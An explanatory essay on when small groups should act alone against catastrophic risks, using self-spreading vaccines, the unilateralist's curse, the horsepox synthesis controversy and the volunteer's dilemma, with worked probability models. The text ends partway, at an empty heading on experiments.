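# When a small group should act alone on a catastrophic risk, and what holding back costs

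## The choice between acting and abstaining

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would seriously damage human well-being worldwide, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or, at the extreme, the end of civilization. Sometimes a small group believes it could lower such a risk by acting without waiting for wider agreement. The action might work, or it might cause a catastrophe that would otherwise not have happened. If the group holds back, the original danger remains, or passes to people who are less ready to deal with it. Decision theory, ethics and the study of governance offer ways of weighing these dangers, which do not always give the same answer.

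Suppose that in the first weeks of a lethal pandemic, a laboratory's staff have made a self-spreading vaccine, a live virus altered so that it passes from person to person and makes people immune. If they infect a few hundred volunteers, the vaccine could reach millions of people who would never get to a clinic. It could also mutate into something harmful, and nobody could recall it. The health ministry has not approved a release and would need months to consider one. The staff mean well and are able to release the vaccine on their own.

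The case is imaginary for humans, but researchers have built self-spreading vaccines for animals. In 1999 a Spanish team caught 147 wild rabbits on Isla del Aire, an island off Spain's eastern coast, vaccinated about half of them against two rabbit diseases and released them all. After 32 days, 56% of the unvaccinated rabbits that the team recaptured had antibodies to both diseases. *The controversial quest to make a 'contagious' vaccine* (Craig, 2022) describes this as the only field trial anyone had attempted. Alec Redwood, who works on a self-spreading vaccine for the rats that carry Lassa fever, told Craig that human use was "stuff of fantasy", though he would still rather have a mature version "in the cupboard".

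Models give the laboratory's hopes some support. Nuismer, May and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling epidemics with transmissible vaccines*, found that a vaccine that spreads even a little from person to person could make an unexpected epidemic much smaller, if vaccination began soon after detection. *Evaluating vectors for the design of a spillover-disrupting Lassa virus transmissible vaccine* simulated vaccinating rats against Lassa virus with a vaccine that spreads slightly less well than its natural parent virus. It still reached about three times the coverage of a conventional vaccine. The fears are harder to quantify. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher quoted in King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022), thinks it "far from clear" that the benefits of such work outweigh its risks.

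### Terms

A group acts unilaterally when it does something that greatly affects others without their agreement. The group can be a person, a laboratory, a firm or a state, but it is small compared with the number of people affected. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any one of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, the twentieth goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. In this example every nation wants the common good, so selfishness plays no part in what goes wrong.

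Abstaining means not taking an action that one could take. A laboratory without a vaccine does not abstain from releasing one.

An unprepared actor is a person, firm or state that would handle the same risk with less care, skill or planning. New Zealand had some in 1997, when a farmer allegedly smuggled in a virus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease, hoping to get rid of his rabbits. Effler (2015), in *Australia’s War against Rabbits*, recounts that other farmers, instead of helping the government control the outbreak, reportedly made "rabbit smoothies" in blenders to spread it. *Emerging infectious diseases in an island ecosystem* describes New Zealand's quarantine system as one of the strictest in the world, but a single smuggler got the virus past it.

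A group commits an error of commission if it takes an action it should not have taken, and an error of omission if it fails to take one it should have. Whether it has made either error depends on whether the true odds favoured acting, not on the outcome. If the laboratory releases a vaccine that had very good odds and the unlikely disaster follows, the staff have had bad luck, but the release may still have been the right decision.

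Those odds can stay in dispute for a long time, as they have in the case of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project, according to Bostrom and colleagues. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overrated the German threat and underrated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to tell whether his disclosure was an error of commission or whether silence would have been an error of omission.

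### What follows if the group abstains

Abstaining needs a justification too, because its value depends on what happens if no one acts. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) shows why with a game of Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse to play, but someone who is broke and ill, with few years left and no money for a cure, might reasonably accept. The odds are the same for both, one bullet in six chambers, and only the life they would return to after refusing is different.

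For the laboratory, saying no could lead to any of three futures, and they differ a great deal.

If the group abstains, nobody else may act, and the world would then face the pandemic with only ordinary vaccines, quarantine and whatever else it already has. But a group that abstains from the release can still pursue safer measures. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher whom Craig interviewed, would rather put effort into disease surveillance and conventional vaccines than into self-spreading ones. If such measures work, they reduce the danger that made the release look attractive.

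If the group holds back, a less careful rival team may release a cruder, less tested vaccine within the month. The history of animal viruses makes this somewhat plausible. In 1952 a man in France released myxoma virus to keep rabbits out of his garden, and the disease devastated rabbits in Europe. In 2018 Spanish scientists began to notice wild hares dying from a myxoma virus that had mixed with another poxvirus and crossed into a new species. The cases of this man and the New Zealand farmer show how few resources a release requires. But they are weak evidence about how often worse groups would replace well-meaning ones, because neither person was trying to prevent a global catastrophe.

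The most attractive reason to abstain is that a legitimate institution may act later. The health ministry or an international body might test the vaccine, consult the people affected, and then approve it or a better one. *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infections* (Streicker, Griffiths et al., 2024) sketches such a route for animals, starting with commitments at the design stage and going on to joint development with stakeholders. But there are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this possibility. First, the institution may never act. When the Isla del Aire team sought European approval in 2000, the regulator asked for further genetic work, the funder did not pay for it, and research of this kind went largely dormant until about 2016. Second, official programmes also fail. Before the smuggling in New Zealand, Australian researchers had kept the rabbit virus in a quarantine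 compound on Wardang Island, and it escaped to the mainland 3 km away despite a careful plan for such an escape.

### The basic comparison

Expected value is the usual tool for comparing choices with uncertain results. A choice's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If only catastrophe matters, and every catastrophe is equally bad, the choice with the higher expected value is the one with the lower total chance of catastrophe.

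Three quantities are enough for a first comparison:

- r, the background risk: the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts.
- e, the effectiveness: the fraction of that risk which the action would remove.
- b, the backfire risk: the chance that the action itself causes a catastrophe.

If the group abstains and nobody else acts, the risk is r. If the group acts, it removes r × e, leaves r × (1 − e) in place, and adds b. Acting therefore lowers the total whenever

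r × e > b.

Suppose the pandemic has a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the vaccine would remove 40% of that risk, and releasing it has a 1% chance of causing a separate catastrophe. Releasing the vaccine would then remove 2 percentage points of risk and add 1, lowering the total from 5% to about 4%. Based on this calculation alone, the laboratory should act.

The margin is narrow. With the other two figures held fixed, the answer changes if the backfire risk is above 2%, if the vaccine removes less than 20% of the danger, or if the background risk is below 2.5%. If safer measures such as surveillance and ordinary vaccines brought the background risk down to 2%, the release would remove only 0.8 percentage points of risk and still add 1. Baum makes a similar point about risky technologies in general, arguing that better conditions in the world make a desperate gamble less attractive.

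So far the comparison assumes that nobody acts if the group abstains. The table adds the other two futures, in which an unprepared actor or an institution acts instead. Its figures are invented. The unprepared actor's vaccine removes 20% of the background risk and has a 3% chance of backfiring. The institution's vaccine removes 60% and has a 0.5% chance of backfiring, but 1 of the 5 percentage points of background risk falls in the months of waiting, when no vaccine can help.

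| What happens | Background risk that remains | Backfire risk | Total, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group acts | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Nobody acts | 5% | none | 5% |
| An unprepared actor acts | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| A legitimate institution acts later | 2.6% | 0.5% | 3.1% |

On these figures, the group's release is clearly better than the unprepared actor's, modestly better than inaction, and worse than waiting for the institution. The group doesn't know which of these alternatives it would face, so it has to weight them by likelihood. If the only alternative to the institution is that nobody acts, abstaining is better once the institution's chance of stepping in exceeds about 53%. If the alternative is the unprepared actor, that chance must exceed about 77%. This calculation also assumes that the group's release would stop the unprepared actor from adding a second one. Much of the disagreement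 over unilateral action is about these probabilities, and groups that want to act have an obvious motive to underestimate the institution's chances.

### Assumptions and omissions

The simple sum of the two risks is exact only if the two catastrophes can't both happen. This hardly matters in the running example. If the remaining 3% risk and the added 1% risk are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.97% instead of 4%.

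When the risks are large, the overlap can change the answer. Baum asks whether humanity should launch an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason across many fields, if it had a 50% chance of killing everyone but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it. If a successful launch removed every other threat, the comparison would be 50% against 60%. If it removed only three quarters of the other risk, humanity should abstain under the simple rule, since the launch would remove 45 points of risk and add 50. But humanity can die out only once, so the remaining 15% risk and the 50% risk from the launch overlap. If the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is 85% × 50%, or 42.5%. The total risk is then 57.5%, still below the 60% risk without the launch.

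The formula also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. If they are not, each side needs a weight for severity. In the running example, a backfire more than twice as bad as the pandemic would reverse the decision. Baum thinks something similar may be true of cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere, because civilization could perhaps endure ordinary warming but collapse if the cooling stopped abruptly and the heat returned at once. In that case he would abstain even if the abrupt stop were unlikely.

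Other omissions are harder to fix with a weight or a correction. The formula treats r, e and b as known, but the group has only estimates of them. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists judged it exceptionally unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, yet their report still called for more work. The formula also leaves out other groups that could take the same action. When any one of them can act alone, the group with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the action is taken. Finally, the formula treats the choice as now or never, so it omits the benefit of keeping the option open until more is known.

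It also counts a death from the vaccine the same as a death from the pandemic, though many people see a moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. And it does not address whether the laboratory has any right to make the choice. Craig reports that most researchers in the field think self-spreading vaccines could never be used on human populations because universal informed consent is impossible to obtain. A lower total risk would not answer that objection, since the vaccine would still infect people without their consent.

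## Why harmful actions happen too often when any one group can act

A laboratory can decide what to do by comparing r × e with b if its figures are right and nobody else is in its position. Suppose instead that ten laboratories hold the same self-spreading vaccine. All ten mean well, but each makes its own estimate of the risks, and a release by any one of them would expose everyone. As with the twenty nations that could each cool the planet, one group can act even if all the others disagree. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, and harmful actions happen too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

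The idea is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. When several firms bid for land with oil under it, the oil is worth roughly the same to all of them, but their estimates of its value differ, and the firm with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. More bidders make this worse, because the highest estimate drifts further from the truth as the group grows. A large group can still judge very well if it pools its members' opinions and they are right more often than not, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century.

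Bostrom and colleagues give Australia's rabbits as one historical example. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying they "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A more disputed example dates from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

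### The model

Let V be the true value of the action for everyone, positive if acting is better than abstaining and negative if it is worse. For the laboratory, V is r × e − b, calculated from the true figures rather than the estimates. Nobody knows V, but each of N groups has an estimate equal to V plus an error. Each error is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other groups' errors. A group acts if its estimate is above zero.

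When V is negative, a group abstains as long as its error is too small to lift the estimate above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. The chance that one group rightly abstains is then F(−V), and the chance that it wrongly acts is 1 − F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N groups abstain with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful action is therefore

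1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the vaccine's true backfire risk is 3%, not the 1% that the laboratory in the running example estimated. A release would then remove 2 percentage points of risk and add 3, so V is −1. Suppose also that the laboratories' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within 1 point of the truth. A single laboratory would mistakenly release the vaccine 15.9% of the time. The table shows what happens when more laboratories can act, both in this case and in one where the release is twice as harmful.

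| Groups able to act | Chance of release if V = −1 | Chance of release if V = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |

With four groups, the harmful release happens about half the time, and with ten it usually happens. The right-hand column matters more for catastrophic risks. A single laboratory would almost never misjudge an action that bad, but with twenty laboratories, at least one would do so more than a third of the time.

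Each group is as likely to underestimate V as to overestimate it. Together, though, the groups are biased toward release, because one large enough overestimate leads to a release while an underestimate changes nothing. For the same reason, the groups together hardly ever miss a good action. If V is +1, a single laboratory would wrongly abstain 15.9% of the time, but five laboratories would all abstain only about once in 10,000 cases.

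The curse is worst for actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing a live virus. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a milder version applies to reversible actions. People waste resources undoing mistakes, some damage may occur before anyone notices it, and groups that disagree may spend money working against each other.

### Reasoning from the decisive case

A group that knows about the curse can correct for it without talking to anyone. Its choice matters only if no other group has acted, since otherwise the vaccine is already out. The group should therefore work out what acting would be worth if every other group that looked at the question had decided against it. Those decisions would be evidence that the group's initial estimate is too high. Economists give the same advice to bidders, who should offer what the goods would be worth if everyone else had bid less.

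In practice, a group makes this correction by acting only when its estimate exceeds a threshold higher than zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a simple case. They assumed that the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the groups' errors are independent and follow a bell curve of the same width. They also assumed that every group knows this, knows how many other groups there are, and uses the same threshold. Under these assumptions, a group on its own should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and 1 with four.

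The laboratory in the running example expected a gain of 1 percentage point. If estimation errors and true values each typically vary by about 1 percentage point, that estimate is high enough to justify acting when no other group could act, or when only one other could. With three others the estimate is borderline, and with four others the laboratory should abstain.

With four groups, the corrected threshold of 1 reduces the chance that somebody takes an action with a true value of −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. But it also prevents some good actions. If the true value is +1, the chance that all four groups abstain rises from under 0.1% to about 6%.

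The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions, especially about how the others behave. If the only other group is naive and acts on any estimate above zero, its inaction is stronger evidence against acting than inaction from a group that requires an estimate of 0.54. The same calculation then gives a threshold of about 0.84. A group may also be unable to tell how many others exist. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in most real cases, where values can rarely be expressed as single comparable numbers. Partly for that reason, they propose a principle of conformity, a general rule that groups in this position should be less ready to act alone.

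### What fully rational groups would do

If every group applies the correction and becomes more cautious, the others' restraint is weaker evidence of what they believe, so each group has less reason for caution. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out where this leads in a simpler game, in which a jury must be unanimous to convict. Any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one laboratory can bring about a release.

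Suppose 15 groups can take an action that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the gain from a good action is as large as the loss from a bad one. Each group receives a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time. The groups care only about the outcome.

If every group acts when its signal is favourable, one group's choice changes the outcome only when the 14 others have all had unfavourable signals. In that case, the group's own favourable signal cancels one unfavourable signal. Each of the remaining 13 makes a bad action three times as likely relative to a good one, so the chance that the action is good is 1 in 1 + 3^13, or about 1 in 1.6 million. The group should therefore abstain, which means rational groups cannot all act whenever their own signals are favourable.

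But never acting does not work either. If the other groups would stay silent whatever their signals, their silence gives no information about those signals. A group with a favourable signal can then be 75% confident that it is right, and should act.

The solution lies in between. Groups with an unfavourable signal abstain, and groups with a favourable one act with some probability x. That probability has to make a group in the decisive case exactly indifferent between acting and abstaining, since otherwise it would not leave the choice to chance. For 15 groups this requires

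0.75 × (1 − 0.75x)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25x)^14.

The left side is the chance, if the action is good, that a group has a favourable signal and the other 14 do not act. The right side is the same chance if the action is bad. The solution is x ≈ 0.145, so a group with a favourable signal acts only about 15% of the time. This is an equilibrium, meaning no group can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

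The table compares this equilibrium with three other ways for the 15 groups to decide.

| How the groups decide | A bad action happens | A good action fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own signal | 98.7% | almost never |
| Rational groups without communication | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| One group chosen in advance decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational groups therefore avoid the worst of the curse. If groups act on their own judgement without considering what it means that nobody else has acted, the chance of a harmful action approaches certainty as groups are added. In the equilibrium between rational groups, that chance levels off at about 42%, and the chance of missing a good action levels off at about 19%.

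That is a real limit on the model, but 15 rational groups that cannot communicate still do worse than one of them would alone. Bad and good actions are equally likely here, so the groups are wrong about 30% of the time overall, while a single group following its own signal would be wrong 25% of the time. The 15 groups do worse because most of what they know doesn't affect the decision. A majority vote uses all 15 signals and is far more accurate.

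The equilibrium also changes with the stakes. If a bad action does twice as much harm as a good one does good, then with many groups the chance of a harmful action falls to about 18%, but the groups miss good actions about 54% of the time. If the harm is at least three times the gain, nobody acts, because a signal that is right 75% of the time can't justify the risk even when the others' inaction is uninformative. Catastrophic risks often have lopsided stakes, so how rational groups should behave depends on whether acting or abstaining could cause the larger loss.

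### Whether people reason this way

Laboratory experiments on juries and auctions offer some evidence. A juror who votes to convict despite private evidence of innocence is like a laboratory that decides not to act despite a favourable estimate, because both expect their choice to change the outcome only if everyone else has seen evidence pointing the other way.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people make a decision like a jury's. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed unanimity, and some could discuss the case before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of the participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. This roughly fits the theory and suggests that at least some people make the correction, or behave as if they do.

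Group verdicts fitted the theory less well. It predicts that a unanimity rule convicts more innocent defendants than a majority rule, but *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports that unanimity convicted fewer in experiments. A model in which people sometimes make mistakes could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts. When one vote can prevent a conviction, one mistake can decide the case, however well the other members reason. Similarly, one careless laboratory team could undo the caution of all the others.

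In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) used a voting experiment to study where the reasoning fails. They separated the ability to imagine that one's vote is decisive from the ability to work out what the others' behaviour would then reveal. Between 50% and 80% of people in the experiment behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Participants mainly had trouble drawing information from hypothetical events.

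A decade later, Esponda and Vespa (2024), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, studied a wider range of problems, including auctions, in which a choice affects the payoff only in some circumstances. People chose differently when the problem was presented in its usual form than when the presentation focused on those circumstances, and this difference accounted for much of their error, including the tendency to bid too high. This suggests a simple exercise for a group that is thinking of acting alone. Its members could write down what they would conclude if they learned that every comparable group had considered the same action and declined.

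These results come from simple games with known probabilities and small stakes. A laboratory deciding whether to release a vaccine has months to think and can hire advisers, which might help. But it would also have to guess how many other groups there are and how good their information is, which participants in the experiments didn't have to do. The experiments give some reason to expect that people will partly correct for the curse, but that some will correct much more than others. These differences make the curse harder to avoid, because the outcome depends on whoever corrects least.

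### Shared errors and different values

The basic model relies heavily on the assumptions that the groups' errors are independent and that there is a single true value they can all be wrong about.

Errors are often partly shared. Ten laboratories may rely on the same animal study or the same simulation of how the virus spreads. This weakens the curse because the estimates vary less, so the highest one is less extreme. If half the variance of each laboratory's error comes from a common source, the chance that at least one of five laboratories takes an action with a true value of −1 falls from 57.8% to about 41%. With ten laboratories, it falls from 82.2% to about 54%. If the errors are entirely shared, the chance with ten laboratories is 15.9%, the same as with one.

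Shared errors also weaken the remedies. When errors are independent, a majority vote among five laboratories would wrongly approve the release only about 3% of the time. But if all five rely on a study that makes the release look 1 percentage point better than it is, each laboratory would approve it half the time, and so would the majority. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting reduces a bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. A group whose whole field agrees with it should therefore ask where the agreement comes from before being reassured by it.

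Differences in values also change the result. Suppose the laboratories agree on r, e and b, but some think a death from the vaccine is twice as bad as a death from the pandemic. There is then no single V for them to estimate. The laboratory whose values most favour a release will go ahead. The others' restraint isn't evidence of a mistake in its reasoning, so it has no reason to lower its estimate in the decisive case. The outcome is still one-sided, because the group keenest to act imposes its values on everyone, but the objection is now about fairness and authority instead of accuracy. Most actual disagreements involve differences in both values and estimates, and a group that wants to act can easily tell itself that its critics merely have different values.

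Private gain makes harmful actions more likely. Suppose that each of five laboratories would profit from a release and counts that profit as equal to half a percentage point of risk. Each would then act on any estimate above −0.5. The chance that a given laboratory takes an action with a true value of −1 rises from 15.9% to about 31%, and the chance that at least one of the five does so rises from 57.8% to about 84%. Pooling their estimates would solve only part of the problem, because even a laboratory with perfect information would accept a small loss to the public for its own profit.

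### The horsepox synthesis

A well-known attempt to apply the model to a real decision concerns the synthesis of horsepox, a virus that may be extinct in nature. In 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta assembled live horsepox from pieces of DNA ordered from commercial suppliers. Noyce, Lederman and Evans (2018), in *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, believed that this was the first complete synthesis of a poxvirus. Seth Lederman heads Tonix Pharmaceuticals, the New York company that paid for the work. According to *Policy Case Study*, by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, the team put the cost at $100,000 and the time at six months, but these figures leave out years of earlier work on the methods.

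Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign wiped it out. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold samples of the virus. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argues that a published method for making horsepox makes it easier to make smallpox, at a time when almost nobody is immune.

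Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether making horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagines 100 scientists who each decide in good faith whether making the virus would benefit humanity. The virus stays unmade only if all 100 decide against it. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, quotes this passage and agrees that leaving such decisions to individual researchers exposes everyone to the consequences of the most extreme judgement among them.

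How well the case fits depends first on whether the synthesis was harmful on balance, and specialists disagree about that. Berger and colleagues list three reasons the team gave for the work: to show that such a synthesis was possible, to develop viruses that attack cancer cells, and to produce a safer smallpox vaccine. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, call the risk clear but unquantifiable, and weigh it against the promise of better tools for fighting cancer and malaria. They also argue that skilled scientists did not need their paper as a blueprint.

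Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the vaccine argument weak. It requires four claims to be true: that modern smallpox vaccines descend directly from horsepox, that horsepox would be a safer vaccine, that existing vaccines are not safe enough, and that there is demand for a new one. He doubts all four. The United States, Japan and Canada had already stockpiled newer vaccines without the heart complications of the older ones, and the US government had said it would focus on improving the vaccines it had.

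DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) take a more favourable view of the horsepox experiment in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*. They note that horsepox is less similar to smallpox than to the usual vaccine virus, so the method might need further work before it could produce smallpox, and that only experienced scientists could attempt it. They also see a downside to deciding in advance that such research has no value. In an earlier article, *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) described the experiment as demonstrating abilities that people already assumed existed.

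*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a more recent assessment, is less reassuring about the skill required. It reports that scientists had considered synthesizing viruses in this family infeasible, and that many molecular biologists could carry out Evans's protocol. The work prompted the American government and companies that sell DNA to consider stricter screening of orders. If that assessment is right, the work revealed more than its defenders acknowledged, though it also led to some useful precautions. Because the true value of the synthesis is still disputed, we can use the case to illustrate the curse but not to confirm it.

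The number of groups is just as uncertain. Lewis's 100 scientists illustrate the argument and are not a count of people who considered making horsepox and declined. If only a few laboratories had the skill and none of the others had thought about it, their inaction was weak evidence about the project's merits. But the World Health Organization committee that oversees research on smallpox virus had an obvious claim to be consulted. Evans sat on the committee, yet it learned of the work only after he had finished it, as Inglesby reports. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the committee, called it "a unilateral act" in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Evans replied that an earlier WHO working group had known of his plans, because he had declared that he was discussing a research contract to synthesize a poxvirus. He and Noyce also had their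 university's approval, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request.

Money is the strongest reason to doubt that horsepox is a good example of the curse. The model assumes that every group acts for the common good, but Tonix hoped to earn a US government voucher for faster review of a new drug, which companies can sell, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tried to stop publication, told NPR that people with obvious conflicts of interest were pushing the work forward. Evans said that he would gain nothing personally from sales of a vaccine, although he worked as a consultant for Tonix. The team may have had both public-spirited and commercial reasons, and nobody can say how it would have decided without the commercial ones. A company that expects to profit may go ahead even if its estimate of the public benefit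 is no more optimistic than anyone else's, so the decision to make the virus is a better example of a conflict of interest than of the curse.

The decision to publish fits the model more closely. Lentzos reports that two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* accepted it. Inglesby points out that even if many journals reject a dangerous paper, one willing journal is enough to publish it. A review panel of about half a dozen people discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks, and its chair told NPR that everyone who weighed in thought the scientific value outweighed the concerns. The panel did not consult outside security experts.

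Reasoning from the decisive case would have helped here. A panel that knows its approval matters only if other journals have refused should ask why they refused. The answer might have been inconclusive, since NPR could establish only that at least one of them had mentioned biosecurity. The panel's unanimity was not strong evidence either, if its members had similar training and overlooked the same things. Its chair, a poxvirus expert, knew Evans well and remarked that nearly everyone in the field knows everyone else. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone objected by the time Tonix announced, in January 2020, that it had also synthesized vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccines.

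The synthesis might not have happened if the people involved had shared what they knew. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a natural sample of horsepox, collected in Mongolia in 1976. Evans located it in 2014 but did not pursue a transfer for Tonix, because he feared that old restrictions might stop the company from selling a vaccine based on it. Lentzos writes that the agency would not have allowed commercial use, but an agency official told NPR that the agency often works with companies and never received a further request. Lederman said that he did not learn of the sample until 2017. He told NPR that he would not have wanted to synthesize the virus had he known that he could get a natural one.

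## Why needed actions can fail to happen

Missed opportunities to act are harder to study than actions that happened, such as the horsepox synthesis, the release of rabbits in Australia and the article on the hydrogen bomb. No one can point to an epidemic that would have been stopped by an action nobody took. But well-meaning groups can also act too little. One group may be able to block all the others. Every group may want the action taken but prefer that another group bear the burden. Or the groups may have grown so wary of acting alone that they no longer ask whether a particular action is worth taking.

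### When any one group can block

Suppose the self-spreading vaccine would cross borders, and five neighbouring governments have agreed that no laboratory may release it unless all five consent. Each government makes its own estimate of V, the value of the release for everyone, and consents if the estimate is above zero. Their errors follow the same pattern as the laboratories', but this time the release is a good idea, with a true value of +1.

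As Bostrom and colleagues point out, the veto case is the same model with the sign reversed, so the earlier percentages still apply. The good release fails 57.8% of the time with five governments and 82.2% with ten, because the most pessimistic estimate now determines the outcome. But the veto rule also lets hardly any bad actions through.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the veto case with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he is not released. A single refusal can likewise block a treaty that every signatory must ratify, and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a substantive resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements on the grounds that it would impede peace talks.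 Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, but think others may come from honest disagreement about the common good. The two kinds are difficult to tell apart because governments tend to defend both in the same terms.

A group with a veto can also reason from the case in which its choice decides the outcome. Its refusal matters only if all the others have consented, and their consent is evidence that its own estimate is too low. The thresholds are those for laboratories with the sign reversed, so each of four governments should refuse only if its estimate is below −1.

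A government should therefore sometimes consent to an action that looks mildly harmful on the government's own evidence. Most officials would not want to defend that decision to a parliamentary inquiry, so they probably veto more often than they should according to the model.

Groups can also create a veto without meaning to. In 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a "bureaucrat's curse", in which everyone can veto everyone else and the most pessimistic person determines what happens. He had seen something close to this in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Someone would ask many people for feedback on a plan, one of them would object strongly, and going ahead would then feel irresponsible even when it was right. MacAskill's footnote thanks Nick Beckstead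 for the name "bureaucrat's curse", though people often credit it to MacAskill.

If a laboratory asks ten advisers about a release worth +1 and gives up whenever any of them thinks it harmful, it will give up 82.2% of the time, even though none of the advisers has formal power to stop the release. Under this rule, asking more people improves the laboratory's information but makes its decision worse. The laboratory would do better to follow the median of all ten estimates, roughly as MacAskill recommends.

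### When every group waits for another

In the models so far, groups care only about the outcome for everyone. But acting often has drawbacks for the group itself, such as expense, legal trouble or danger to its staff. It also exposes the group to blame. MacAskill observes that people criticize those who try something and make mistakes, but hardly ever those who fail to start an organization that should have existed.

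Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which this kind of cost can prevent an action that everybody wants. If at least one of N groups acts, every group gains a benefit u, and if nobody acts, nobody gains anything. Each group that acts incurs a cost c, smaller than u. A group would therefore rather act than lose the benefit, but it would prefer that another group act instead.

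If the groups could talk, they could choose one of their number to act and perhaps compensate it. Suppose they can't, and that all of them reason in the same way. Let q be the chance that any one group abstains. A group that acts gets u − c for certain. A group that abstains gets u unless all the other N − 1 groups abstain too, so it can expect u × (1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium these two amounts must be equal, since otherwise every group would make the same choice and each would then want to change it. This gives

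q^(N−1) = c/u, so q = (c/u)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody acts when all N groups abstain, which happens with probability q^N, or

(c/u)^(N/(N−1)).

The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth of what each group would gain.

| Groups able to act | Chance that a given group acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

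A single group would always act, but failure becomes more likely as groups are added. Each group is indifferent between acting and waiting only when the chance that all the others abstain is 20%, so that chance stays the same however many others there are. The action fails to happen only if the group itself also abstains. In a pair, each group acts 80% of the time, so the chance that both abstain is only 4%. In a large crowd, each group almost never acts, so the chance of failure rises towards 20%.

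The groups gain nothing on average from having one another. Each can expect u − c, exactly what it would get by acting itself.

Concern for others makes the dilemma much milder. If each of ten groups counts the benefit to all ten rather than only its own, the loss from acting is 2% of the benefit instead of 20%, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 17% to about 1.3%. The dilemma is therefore most serious when the loss is heavy and personal. For example, laboratory staff who expect to go to prison for releasing a vaccine may strongly hope that another laboratory releases it first.

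### What happens in experiments

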